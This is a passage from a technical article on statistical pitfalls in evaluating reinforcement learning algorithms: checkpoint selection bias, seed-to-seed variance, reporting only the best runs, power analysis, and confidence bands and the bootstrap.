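Lange and colleagues recommend using a small test to shortlist candidates and an extended test to choose among them. At four minutes a test, an extended round for five candidates takes up to 100 minutes. For a comparison between algorithms, the winner would need another round of tests, because the results in the table were also used to choose it. With only five candidates, the remaining inflation in the winner's result is small and could hardly explain a 0.44-degree difference in tilt.

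### When selection is part of the algorithm

TD7 selects checkpoints during training. Fujimoto and colleagues added this step because TD7's predecessor, TD3, was unstable. In the last million of five million training steps, there was roughly a 30 percent chance that at least one of the ten evaluations after a given TD3 evaluation would be 50 percent worse than it.

TD7 freezes its policy, assesses it on training episodes, and then carries out the updates it postponed. It assesses each policy on one episode for the first 750,000 steps and on up to 20 after that. Because TD7 compares policies by their worst episodes, it can stop an assessment as soon as one episode scores below the checkpoint's worst, which saves time on bad policies.

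A lucky assessment can give a checkpoint a score that better policies later fail to reach. The risk is greatest at the beginning of training, when a single good episode is enough to set that score. TD7 therefore multiplies the checkpoint's score by 0.9 once, when it switches to assessing policies over 20 episodes.

This selection needs no extra environment steps because the assessment episodes are also training data. However, it slows learning, since the agent keeps collecting data with an old policy. A variant that allowed up to 50 assessment episodes from the start scored 6,658 on HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps, compared with 15,031 for standard TD7. The learning curve already includes this slowdown.

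TD7's published scores come from ten separate test episodes that aren't used to train the networks or choose the checkpoint, so they have no selection bias. But TD7 was tested with its saved policy, while TD3, SAC and the other competitors were tested with their current policies.

Whether that is fair depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A user who installs TD7 also gets its checkpoint mechanism, which needs no extra environment steps, so the score reflects what that user will get. But TD7 also has new ways of representing states and actions, and a reader may credit these with a lead that comes from saving the best policy, which almost any competing algorithm could do too.

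Fujimoto and colleagues supply most of the missing comparisons. After a million steps, with ten runs each, the averages were:

| Task | TD3, current policy | TD3, checkpoint | TD7, current policy | TD7, checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,574 | 10,255 | 17,420 | 17,434 |
| Hopper | 3,226 | 3,414 | 2,940 | 3,512 |
| Walker2d | 3,946 | 3,266 | 5,765 | 6,097 |
| Ant | 3,942 | 3,843 | 8,748 | 8,509 |
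| Humanoid | 5,165 | 5,349 | 7,162 | 7,429 |

TD7 leads TD3 by at least 1,800 points on four tasks, whether both algorithms use their current policies or both use checkpoints, so checkpoint selection cannot explain those leads. On Hopper, the published comparison sets TD7's checkpoint against TD3's current policy, and TD7 leads by 286 points. TD3 leads by 286 if both use their current policies, and TD7 leads by 98 if both use checkpoints. TD7's 95 percent confidence intervals on Hopper extend between 315 and 636 points either side of the average, so these runs do not establish which algorithm is better there.

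Adding checkpoints to TD3 also changes when it trains, so the TD3 columns do not perfectly isolate the effect of selection. The change in training times may be why TD3's Walker2d score fell by 680 points. The two TD7 columns come from the same training procedure and differ only in which policy is tested.

Checkpoints matter more in comparisons with stronger competitors. After five million steps on Walker2d, TD7 scores 7,397 and TD3+OFE, a version of TD3 with a different kind of learned input features, scores 6,379. Without checkpoints, TD7 scores 6,519, and its lead shrinks from 1,018 points to 140, which is smaller than either algorithm's margin of error. TD3+OFE had no checkpoints in this study, so TD7's published lead on this task may come mostly from using them.

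A paper that proposes an algorithm with built-in selection should therefore include a table like the one above, covering every important competitor. If there is time for only one extra experiment, giving the strongest competitor the same selection mechanism is the most useful. The exact selection rule seems to matter less. When Fujimoto and colleagues selected checkpoints by the mean of 20 episodes instead of the worst episode, the averages after five million steps changed by less than 5 percent on every task.

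### Checkpoints of language models

Developers face the same choice when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models, of about a billion parameters or fewer, on three sets of problems. They used three seeds for each combination of model and problem set, and each run had ten checkpoints. They propose picking the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the training problems where the model was least confident.

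The researchers counted small differences as ties and found that this rule gave the best or equal best result in 20 of 36 comparisons, while the last checkpoint did so in seven. Choosing by reward on a separate validation set won none of the 12 comparisons for models trained on one of the problem sets. A validation set can only show which checkpoint is best for problems like its own, and here the validation problems resembled the training problems, while the final tests were different and often harder. In MuJoCo, selection episodes and report episodes come from the same task, so this finding doesn't contradict the PPO results.

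The evidence for the new rule is also weak. One of the four tests has only 50 problems, so a single answer is worth two percentage points. On that test, one model averaged 52.5 percent when chosen by validation and 50.8 percent under the new rule, with a standard deviation of 13.9 across the validation runs. Nguyen and colleagues also set the share of difficult problems for each model and training set to the value that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500. They then reported MATH-500 as one of the four tests, so the MATH-500 result has the selection bias that a second set of problems would have prevented.

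In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used separate problems to choose checkpoints and to test them. They studied 60 training runs on mathematics, in which models learned from worked examples instead of rewards. Choosing by accuracy on about 300 validation problems instead of 32 raised accuracy on independent problems by 0.32 percentage points. Yet the chosen checkpoints beat the final ones by only 0.01 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss, a common measure of how well a model predicts the reference answers, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint. The final checkpoint can therefore be hard to beat, though these results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where training is often less steady.

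Chang and colleagues also measured selection bias directly. They split the test problems in half, chose a checkpoint on one half and compared its gain over the final checkpoint on both:

bias = gain on the half used for choosing − gain on the other half.

Researchers can adapt this method to old training logs if they saved the return of every test episode. If each checkpoint was tested on ten episodes, they can choose the checkpoint with the highest mean return over its first five and score it on its other five, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This gives a score without selection bias for a policy chosen on five episodes, as long as the random variation in the two halves is independent. The score is noisy for a single run, but computing it requires no new simulations or saved networks.

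## How far results move with the random seed

Careful testing gives an accurate score for the policies of one run, but that score doesn't show how a second run of the same algorithm would have ended. The seed determines the network's initial weights, the random actions of exploration, the starting positions of the training episodes and, in off-policy methods, the samples drawn from the replay buffer. Each of these matters little by itself. But because the policy generates its own training data, small differences at the start can grow into differences of thousands of points. An agent that takes a few good steps early on collects more of them, while a less lucky one may learn to stand still.

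### One algorithm, two curves

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017). They tuned TRPO and DDPG on Hopper and HalfCheetah, then trained each algorithm ten times with its best settings, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, as if two different algorithms were being compared. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two average curves were far apart. A t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. On Hopper it gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18, a difference that chance often produces. The DDPG curves also differed between groups.

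Henderson and colleagues published the HalfCheetah result in the same year, with identical t and p values. The two papers share three authors and took their TRPO and DDPG code from the same sources. They almost certainly describe one experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Later accounts have also changed the details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that Henderson and colleagues varied the seeds of PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on six MuJoCo tasks, although TD3 did not appear until 2018. Henderson and colleagues tested TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR on at most four tasks, and their seed experiment covered only TRPO and DDPG on two.

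Both papers conclude that seeds alone can produce statistically different distributions, which cannot be literally true here because all ten runs came from one algorithm with one set of settings. The runs are therefore draws from one distribution, and any significant difference between the groups is a false alarm. A valid test gives a false alarm at p < 0.05 in about one random split out of 20, but at p < 0.0016 in only about one out of 600, so the published p-value needs an explanation.

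One possibility is the choice of split. Ten runs can form two groups of five in

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{10}{5} = 126$$

ways, and in a typical set of ten about six of these splits will reach p < 0.05. One of the 126 puts the five best runs on one side and the five worst on the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, that split has a t of about 4.2 and a p of about 0.003. Anyone who keeps splitting until the curves look different will succeed. Both papers describe the division as random, though, so this may not be what happened.

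The test itself is a more likely explanation. The published t and p values don't match because each is an average over t-tests from the whole of training. With five runs on each side, a single t of 9.09 would give a p of about 0.00002. Averaging over thousands of points adds no independent observations, because a run that is ahead at iteration 3,000 is nearly always still ahead at 3,001. There are still only ten, one per run. It is also unclear what counted as one observation in each test. For a different comparison, Islam and colleagues say that they applied the t-test to sample rollouts (episodes). If they did so here too, they counted many episodes from the same run as independent, which makes the standard error too small and t too large.

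A cleaner test would give each run one score and compare the actual split with all 126 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five. The smallest p-value this test could produce is 1/126, or about 0.008, so getting 0.0016 from ten runs requires further assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

The practical warning doesn't depend on the p-value. In the invented Hopper example from earlier, the scores of single runs had a standard deviation of 524 points when each test had ten episodes. The difference between two five-run averages of the same algorithm then has a standard deviation of

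$$524 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 331$$

Half of all such comparisons would show a gap of more than 220 points, and one in 20 would show a gap of more than 650. In a quarter of comparisons, a copy of TRPO presented as a new algorithm would score more than 220 points higher than the original.

### Why some intervals are ten times wider than others

Henderson and colleagues also used the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain a five-run average is. They drew five scores from the five runs with replacement, so some runs could appear more than once and others not at all, and averaged them. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the spread of the averages to get a 95 percent interval. With only five runs, such intervals tend to be too narrow.

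| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: mean (interval) | Width as share of mean | Hopper: mean (interval) | Width as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 58% | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 108% |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 73% | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 53% |
| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 74% | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) | 10% |
| TRPO | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 37% | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 7% |

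Because of these differences, the size of a lead is weak evidence of whether it is real. On the Hopper task, TRPO beat PPO by 9 percent, and the t-test gave p = 0.033. On Walker2d, ACKTR beat DDPG by 44 percent, but p was 0.33.

The tasks are part of the explanation. On Hopper, staying upright earns about 1,000 points, and a decent hop adds perhaps 2,000 more. The TRPO and PPO runs all seem to have reached that range, so their scores are close together. On HalfCheetah, nearly all the return comes from speed, so two runs that produce different gaits can end thousands of points apart.

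Hopper is harder for DDPG, and Henderson and colleagues attribute this to how DDPG explores. Random noise in the actions easily topples an unstable robot, which ends the episode, so the critic learns from data full of failures. A policy can avoid falling by learning only to stay upright until time runs out. If this happens in some runs and the robot learns to hop in others, the average of five runs depends heavily on how many of each there are.

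The algorithms also differ in how much one unlucky batch of data can change the policy. TRPO and PPO limit the size of each policy update, and in these experiments they used fresh batches of 5,000 and 2,048 steps, respectively. That probably helps explain their narrow intervals on Hopper, but PPO's interval on HalfCheetah is still the widest in its column relative to the mean. A narrow interval doesn't always mean good performance, since TRPO has both the narrowest interval and by far the lowest score on HalfCheetah.

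Some apparent variation between seeds is actually variation between episodes. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with ten seeds each, and tested every trained policy on 100 games. For some combinations of algorithm and game, all ten policies had much the same wide range of scores. A researcher who tested each policy on only a few games would have seen ten different averages and attributed the differences to the seeds. In Space Invaders, by contrast, the scores formed two clusters only when the policies were pooled. On Q*bert, single policies trained with A2C produced two clusters of scores, and the overall mean of 2,425 fell between them, at a score the policies rarely achieved. Playing 100 games with a finished policy takes much less computation than training another one, and it shows whether the variation is between seeds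 or between episodes.

### Whether the spread has shrunk

The most direct recent evidence comes from Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks, 11 from Gymnasium's MuJoCo collection and 48 from the DeepMind Control suite. PPO had ten million steps per run and SAC one million. On the 48 control-suite tasks they also trained TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn to predict how the environment will respond and use the predictions to plan. The score of a run was its average return over all training episodes, so exploration counts. Their measure of spread is

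$$\text{spread} = \frac{\text{95th percentile} - \text{5th percentile}}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}$$

Returns in the DeepMind Control suite range from 0 to 1,000, so a spread of 20 percent means that a run near the top beats a run near the bottom by 200 points. These are the averages over 21 of its tasks:

| Algorithm | Spread over the whole run | Spread over the last 100,000 steps |
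|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 17% |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 11% |

Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 tasks because at least one algorithm scored below 200 on them even in its 95th-percentile run. Runs that all fail have similar scores, which would make a failing algorithm look consistent. TD-MPC is consistent on the tasks it can learn, but it stayed below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks. For comparison, they trained ordinary supervised models, such as image classifiers, 100 times each, and the spread never exceeded 5 percent.

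Scores from different runs often do not follow a bell curve. About two thirds of the score distributions for PPO and SAC failed a statistical test of normality. On a task called pendulum-swingup, 30 percent of PPO runs failed with scores near zero, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. For example, if 30 percent of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so the band extends from 193 to 927 and leaves out every failure. A band of one standard error shows even less of the variation between runs, because it shrinks as the author adds runs, even if their scores vary as much as before. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting every run faintly and highlighting the actual runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With five runs, an author can simply plot all five.

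Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 experiments with the same tasks and measures, so any comparison over time is rough. DDPG's interval on HalfCheetah implies a standard deviation between runs of about a third of its mean. In the *CARE-VI* results mentioned earlier, TD7, an algorithm from 2023, had a standard deviation of 30 percent of its mean on Ant, though with only three runs. PPO, which dates from 2017 and remains a common baseline, had the widest spread in the 2026 study. Adding normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale, narrowed PPO's spread but generally left SAC's unchanged or widened it. TD-MPC was more consistent than the newer TD-MPC2. Some current methods are clearly more consistent than others, but there is no sign that large variation between seeds has disappeared.

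The spread matters less when the gap between the algorithms is large. Tanaka and Mahmood also ran DQN and the later algorithm Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games. The spread was considerable for both, at 17 percent for DQN and 14 percent for Rainbow. But Rainbow's 5th-percentile runs averaged 49 percent on the normalised scale, while DQN's 95th-percentile runs averaged 28 percent, so in most games a single run of each would probably have ranked them correctly.

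Faster simulators have made it easier to measure the spread across seeds. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved safety tasks to a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks. They used the extra speed to train each method ten times, for 500 million steps per run. *ProDVI* (2026) still trains each method five times per task, as Henderson and colleagues did.

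Variation between seeds can hide a modest improvement even in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy does not collect its own data. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes the variance between seeds as small, at 0.001 to 0.006, for offline agents that learn to reach given goals. If success rates run from 0 to 1, the square roots of those variances give standard deviations of about 3 to 8 percentage points. Language models trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem. According to *What Broke & Why*, confirming a gain of two percentage points would take about a hundred seeds.

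### Why fixing the seed does not help

Using the same seed every time makes the results match without making them more accurate, because it repeats one draw from the distribution.

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) measured how much results vary with the random seed when a simulated drone learns to hover. They trained PPO five times with a single seed and five times with different seeds, for 500,000 steps each, and tested every checkpoint on the same 20 episodes.

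| Runs | Final return | Matching checkpoints identical |
|---|---|---|
| Five with the same seed | 18.43 ± 0.00 | 100% |
| Five with different seeds | 18.08 ± 1.27 | 0% |

The five same-seed runs produced identical networks at every checkpoint, and a hundred more would have done the same. Their standard deviation of zero therefore gives no information about how PPO performs with other seeds. The repeated seed's score happened to be close to the average, but it could equally have been one or two points away, and the five identical results would have looked just as certain.

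Haridevan and colleagues had to engineer this degree of repeatability. Robot simulations in Gazebo, the simulator they used, usually exchange actions and observations with the learning program through separate messaging software. Its delays vary, so the same action can reach the robot at a different moment each time. To avoid this, they ran the simulator and the learner in one process, advanced them in lockstep, and kept the hardware the same.

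On graphics processors, running an algorithm twice with the same seed may not give the same result. Agarwal and colleagues ran DER, the Atari algorithm compared with CURL earlier, 100 times and then another 100 times with the same seeds. They set the seed in Python and in both numerical libraries that the program used. If the seed had determined the outcome, runs with the same seed would have matched and the correlation between the two sets would have been 1, but it was quite small.

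The cause is that these processors split a long sum among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Computers round every intermediate result, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. This is harmless in most programs, but in reinforcement learning a tiny difference in the weights can eventually change an action. The action changes the data, and from then on the two runs learn from different experience. Software settings can prevent some of this. *ProDVI*, for example, publishes its five seeds and forces Nvidia's neural-network library to compute in a repeatable way. Agarwal and colleagues say that in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, a fixed seed gives the same results only on the same hardware.

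If a setup isn't fully repeatable, a seed that gave a high score yesterday may give an average one today, so an author who searches for the best seed finds a lucky run and may not be able to reproduce it. In a fully repeatable setup, the same seed reproduces the lucky run, but probably only until someone changes the code, since even a small change can alter the rest of the run.

Fixed seeds help with finding bugs and let others repeat a run exactly where the software permits. Many authors also give both algorithms the same list of seeds, as Henderson and colleagues did. This is harmless, but it doesn't make the runs matched pairs. Two algorithms that share a seed may start with the same weights, but once their updates differ, they take different actions and the shared random numbers affect them differently. Unless an author has checked that the paired scores are correlated, the analysis should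 treat the runs as unpaired.

### Reporting only the best runs

Researchers can also respond to the variation by leaving out the bad runs. Islam and colleagues found that the code library they used for TRPO included a routine for finding the best random seed. Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs behind the results of seven earlier papers, two of which reported only their top runs.

Even when the runs differ only by luck, this raises the score, for the same reason that averaging the best evaluations within a run does. The following excesses assume a bell curve, and the last column uses the invented standard deviation of 400 points between Hopper runs:

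| Runs reported | Excess in standard deviations | Excess on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Best 3 of 5 | 0.55 | 220 |
| Best 3 of 8 | 0.92 | 370 |
| Best 5 of 50 | 1.70 | 680 |

*Introspective Experience Replay* (Kumar and Nagaraj, 2022), which proposes a new way of choosing samples from the replay buffer, gives the most developed defence of dropping the worst runs. Kumar and Nagaraj trained each method five times per task and reported the average of the best three runs. In their view, an algorithm either works and gets a characteristic score or breaks down and earns nothing, so a run that fails badly is better seen as a fault than as an ordinary low score. With few runs, they argue, the plain average mostly reflects how many faults each algorithm happened to have, and dropping the worst runs shows how the algorithm scores when it works.

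They support this with a simulation of three algorithms that score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 when they work and that each fail in half of their runs. Over 500 simulated trials with 20 tasks each, averaging the top runs identified the best algorithm more often than averaging all of them. The advantage holds under these assumptions, as a smaller case shows. With two algorithms that score 0.9 and 1.0 when they work, and five runs of each, the better one wins 69 percent of comparisons on the top-three average and 62 percent on the plain average. Once three runs have worked, further successes don't change the top-three average, so luck in the number of failures has less influence.

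But the simulation gives every algorithm the same failure rate. That assumption removes the main thing a user would want to know about faults, which is how often each algorithm has them. Suppose instead that a risky algorithm scores 1.0 in 60 percent of runs and 0 in the rest, while a steady one scores 0.9 every time. The risky algorithm's true mean is 0.6. This is how its five runs can turn out:

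| Runs that work | Probability | Average of best three | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The risky algorithm beats 0.9 on the top-three average whenever at least three of its five runs work, which happens in 68 percent of comparisons. It wins on the average of all five only when every run works, which happens in 8 percent. Any algorithm that works even slightly more than half the time would win most top-three comparisons against the steady one.

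Counting the tasks that each algorithm wins makes the problem worse. Over 20 tasks, the risky algorithm would win about 14 and look clearly superior. Kumar and Nagaraj summarise their results this way, with their method best on 11 of 13 tasks. This doesn't mean that their method is unreliable, although they report sudden drops in performance and quick recoveries on tasks such as HalfCheetah and Ant. But they present reliability as one of the method's strengths, and the two omitted runs per task would best test that claim.

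Kumar and Nagaraj themselves reject reporting the single best run because it greatly overestimates performance. They had tuned a competing method by trying many settings and keeping the best result, but when they retrained it with those settings, it did much worse. Reporting the top three of five runs also overstates performance, though by less, because it still selects runs by their results.

A user could of course train several copies and install the best. Agarwal and colleagues answer, as described earlier, that this is a different algorithm, which they call $A^N$, where A is the original and N the number of runs. The two invented algorithms show why the distinction matters. If the user can recognise a working policy, the expected score of the risky algorithm's best run is

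$$1 - 0.4^N$$

That is 0.6 for one run, 0.84 for two, 0.94 for three and 0.99 for five. Someone who can do only one or two runs should choose the steady algorithm, while someone who can do three should choose the risky one, unless tripling the steady algorithm's training would lift it above 0.94. The average of the best three out of five fits neither situation, because it counts the training of only one run but uses five and mixes the scores of three policies.

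Evaluating $A^5$ properly takes several sets of five runs, but researchers who already have a larger pool can get by with fewer new runs by averaging the best score over all possible groups. For example, if 12 out of 20 runs worked, only 56 of the 1,140 possible groups of three contain no working run, so the estimated chance that the best of three works is 0.95. Because the groups overlap, this estimate still rests on only 20 runs. In practice, the scores used to pick the best run are also noisy, so the chosen policy needs a second test, as a chosen checkpoint does. Clary and colleagues list this among their remedies.

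A better use of Kumar and Nagaraj's idea of faults is to report two numbers: the share of runs that failed and the average score of the rest. The result for the risky algorithm would then be "40 percent failed, the others scored 1.0", which lets both kinds of user decide. The author has to set the threshold for failure before seeing the results. If a run stopped because the computer crashed, the author can repeat it instead of counting it as a failure, as long as crashed runs that were going well are repeated too.

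## Choosing the number of runs and the interval to report

How many runs a comparison needs depends on how much the runs vary and on how small a difference the author wants to detect. Take two algorithms on one task. Suppose that the runs of each have a standard deviation of s, and that the algorithms truly differ by d points. With n runs each, chance gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of s√(2/n). A test at the 5 percent level declares a difference when the observed one exceeds about 1.96 of these standard deviations. To pass that mark in 80 percent of experiments, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it:

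$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\, s \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

The 80 percent is the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference of size d if there is one. If s is 1,000 points, detecting a difference of 1,000 takes about 16 runs of each algorithm, and detecting 500 takes about 63, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs required. *What Broke & Why* applies the same calculation to language models. With a standard deviation of five percentage points between runs, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs and detecting a three-point gain takes 44.

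The author should choose d before training anything, as the smallest difference that would matter to a user.

### What five runs can detect

For n = 5 the formula gives d = 1.77 s, but it treats s as known. An author with five runs has to estimate s from those same runs, which raises the detectable difference to about 2 s. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured power in simulated experiments with bell-shaped scores. These are their results for Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that allows the two algorithms to have different spreads:

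| Runs of each algorithm | d = 0.5 s | d = s | d = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

For the invented Hopper algorithms, whose runs had a standard deviation of 524 points, five runs of each would reliably detect only differences of about 1,050 points or more. Yet small numbers of runs are common. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) counted the runs in 18 papers that used MuJoCo tasks at a major machine-learning conference in 2022. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

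Low power also exaggerates the differences that get published. With five runs per algorithm, an observed difference normally has to reach about 1.46 s to be significant. If s is 1,000 and the true difference is 500, a significant result will usually show a difference of at least about 1,460, roughly three times the true one.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

An author who doesn't know s can estimate it from a few preliminary runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compare two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's parameters. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). They calculated that the chance of detecting a difference of that size was 49 percent with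 five runs of each and would be 81 percent with ten. With ten runs of each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant.

Their calculation covers a difference in one direction only. The formula above, which allows for either direction, gives 12 runs. More seriously, they estimated both s and d from five runs. The observed difference of 1,382 had a standard error of about 745, so the true difference could easily have been half as large. According to Colas and colleagues, an unlucky pilot of five runs could also underestimate s by 40 percent, which would lead a researcher to plan seven runs when 17 are needed.

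They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. Few authors have the compute for a pilot four times the size of a typical experiment. Somebody else's released results can replace the pilot if they cover the same algorithm, task and code and list every run separately.

### Choosing a test

A test can also give false alarms more often than its stated 5 percent of the time. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five DDPG runs on HalfCheetah, with the same code and settings, and got p = 0.031, a false alarm like the one from the split TRPO runs of Henderson and colleagues. One such result proves little, so Colas and colleagues measured the rate by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With groups of five, Welch's test gave false alarms slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and a bootstrap test about 10 percent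 of the time.

Of the six tests the 2019 study compared on several shapes of distribution, Welch's test was the most robust. The Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores, gave many false alarms when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's symmetric, despite its reputation for being safe when scores do not follow a bell curve. More runs made this worse. Welch's test still had a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent in some skewed cases, so Colas and colleagues suggest testing at the 1 percent level when in doubt. This raises the 15.7 in the formula to 23.4, which means about 50 percent more runs.

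Comparing several algorithms also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four algorithms make six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5 percent level gives roughly a 20 percent chance of at least one false alarm if all four are equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, the constant becomes 24.2.

### Adding runs until the result is clear

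Starting with five runs and adding more only if the result is unclear is a mistake with an ordinary test, because every look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Testing five times at the 5 percent level gives an overall false-alarm rate of about 14 percent.

AdaStop divides the permitted error among the looks. With six rounds of five runs, it works as follows:

1. Train each algorithm five times.
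2. Compare the observed difference with the differences that result from reassigning the scores to the two algorithms in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways. This is a permutation test.
3. Stop if the observed difference is extreme enough. Each round may use about a sixth of the 5 percent.
4. Otherwise train each algorithm five more times and test again, up to 30 runs each.

After the first round, the ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a sixth of 5 percent of 126 is about one. The test can therefore stop then only if all five runs of one algorithm beat all five of the other. This happened on HalfCheetah, where Mathieu and colleagues distinguished SAC from PPO, TRPO and DDPG with five runs of each. On Hopper, ten runs distinguished SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but 30 runs did not distinguish it from PPO. The paper describes SAC and PPO as performing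 equally, which is too strong because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

The procedure reduces the number of runs only modestly when two algorithms are close. Mathieu and colleagues simulated it 1,000 times, using scores that Colas and colleagues had released from 192 runs each of SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah. With five rounds of four runs, it detected the difference 82 percent of the time and used 12 runs of each algorithm on average, while the usual tests needed 15 to detect it 80 percent of the time. That schedule allows at most 20 runs of each, though, and Mathieu and colleagues advise allowing at least 30. With six rounds of five, the procedure used 14.5 runs on average and detected the difference 88 percent of the time.

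Mathieu and colleagues chose a permutation test because its false-alarm rate is correct for any number of runs, provided that equally good algorithms also have the same distribution of scores. Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests below ten runs, but their warning may come from a fault in their code. With two runs of each algorithm, the four scores can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a correct test can't give a p-value below 1/3, yet theirs reported differences in about 30 percent of experiments of this size. The false-alarm rate can be wrong, however, when two algorithms have the same mean score but different distributions. In an extreme simulation with equal means, where one algorithm usually scored a little lower than the other but occasionally much higher, AdaStop reported a difference 20 percent of the time.

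### Three kinds of shaded band

The shaded band around a learning curve can represent three different quantities. The standard deviation, s, describes how far single runs lie from the average. The standard error, s/√n, describes how far the average of n runs is likely to lie from the true mean. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true mean in 95 percent of repeated experiments. For bell-shaped scores it is the average plus or minus t standard errors, where t is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for 20. For the invented Hopper algorithm, the bands are:

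| Band | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | ± 524 | ± 524 |
| Standard error | ± 234 | ± 117 |
| 95% confidence interval | ± 650 | ± 245 |

Suppose that two such algorithms average 3,000 and 3,500 over five runs. With standard-error bands, the first algorithm's band ends at 3,234 and the second's starts at 3,266, so the plot shows a gap. With either of the other kinds of band, the two bands overlap heavily. The p-value for the difference in means is about 0.17, so the gap is misleading.

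With 20 runs and the same averages, the p-value falls below 0.01. The standard-deviation bands overlap as much as before because they show the spread of the runs, not the uncertainty of the average. The confidence intervals for the two averages now barely avoid overlapping. Such intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If the averages were 3,000 and 3,400, for example, the intervals would overlap but p would be about 0.02. It is better to calculate a confidence interval for the difference itself, which in the 500-point example runs from about −260 to 1,260 with five runs and from about 165 to 835 with 20.

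If a caption reads only "shaded area shows the error", readers have to guess which kind of band is plotted, and the possible bands differ almost threefold in width. Plotting every run, as Tanaka and Mahmood recommend, avoids this problem. Colas and colleagues also advise it when there are fewer than about ten runs.

### The bootstrap, and why it fails with three runs

The bootstrap, which Henderson and colleagues used for their five-run averages, does not assume a bell curve. It resamples the observed scores thousands of times, averages each resample, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those averages as the ends of a 95 percent interval.

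The method uses the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the algorithm could produce, which works poorly with only three runs. Suppose they score 2,400, 3,000 and 3,300. The chance of drawing the lowest score three times is 1/27, or 3.7 percent, so the 2.5th percentile is 2,400. The upper end is 3,300 for the same reason, so the interval is just the range of the observed scores. If each run is equally likely to land above or below the true mean, all three land on the same side a quarter of the time. The interval then misses the mean, so its error rate is 25 percent instead of the nominal 5 percent.

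With five runs, the bootstrap interval is on average about 37 percent narrower than the t interval, and for bell-shaped scores it misses the true mean about 15 percent of the time. Taking more resamples doesn't correct this, because it adds no new runs. Advice on the number of runs varies. Colas and colleagues set the minimum for a bootstrap test at 20 runs in 2018 and raised it to 50 in 2019. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for single Atari games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and that even 30 were too few for many games.

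### From one task to a suite

Pooling scores from several tasks makes better use of a few runs per task, but the scores first need normalising. Atari papers usually scale scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an average human player gets 1. On the DeepMind Control suite, researchers can divide each score by the maximum return of 1,000.

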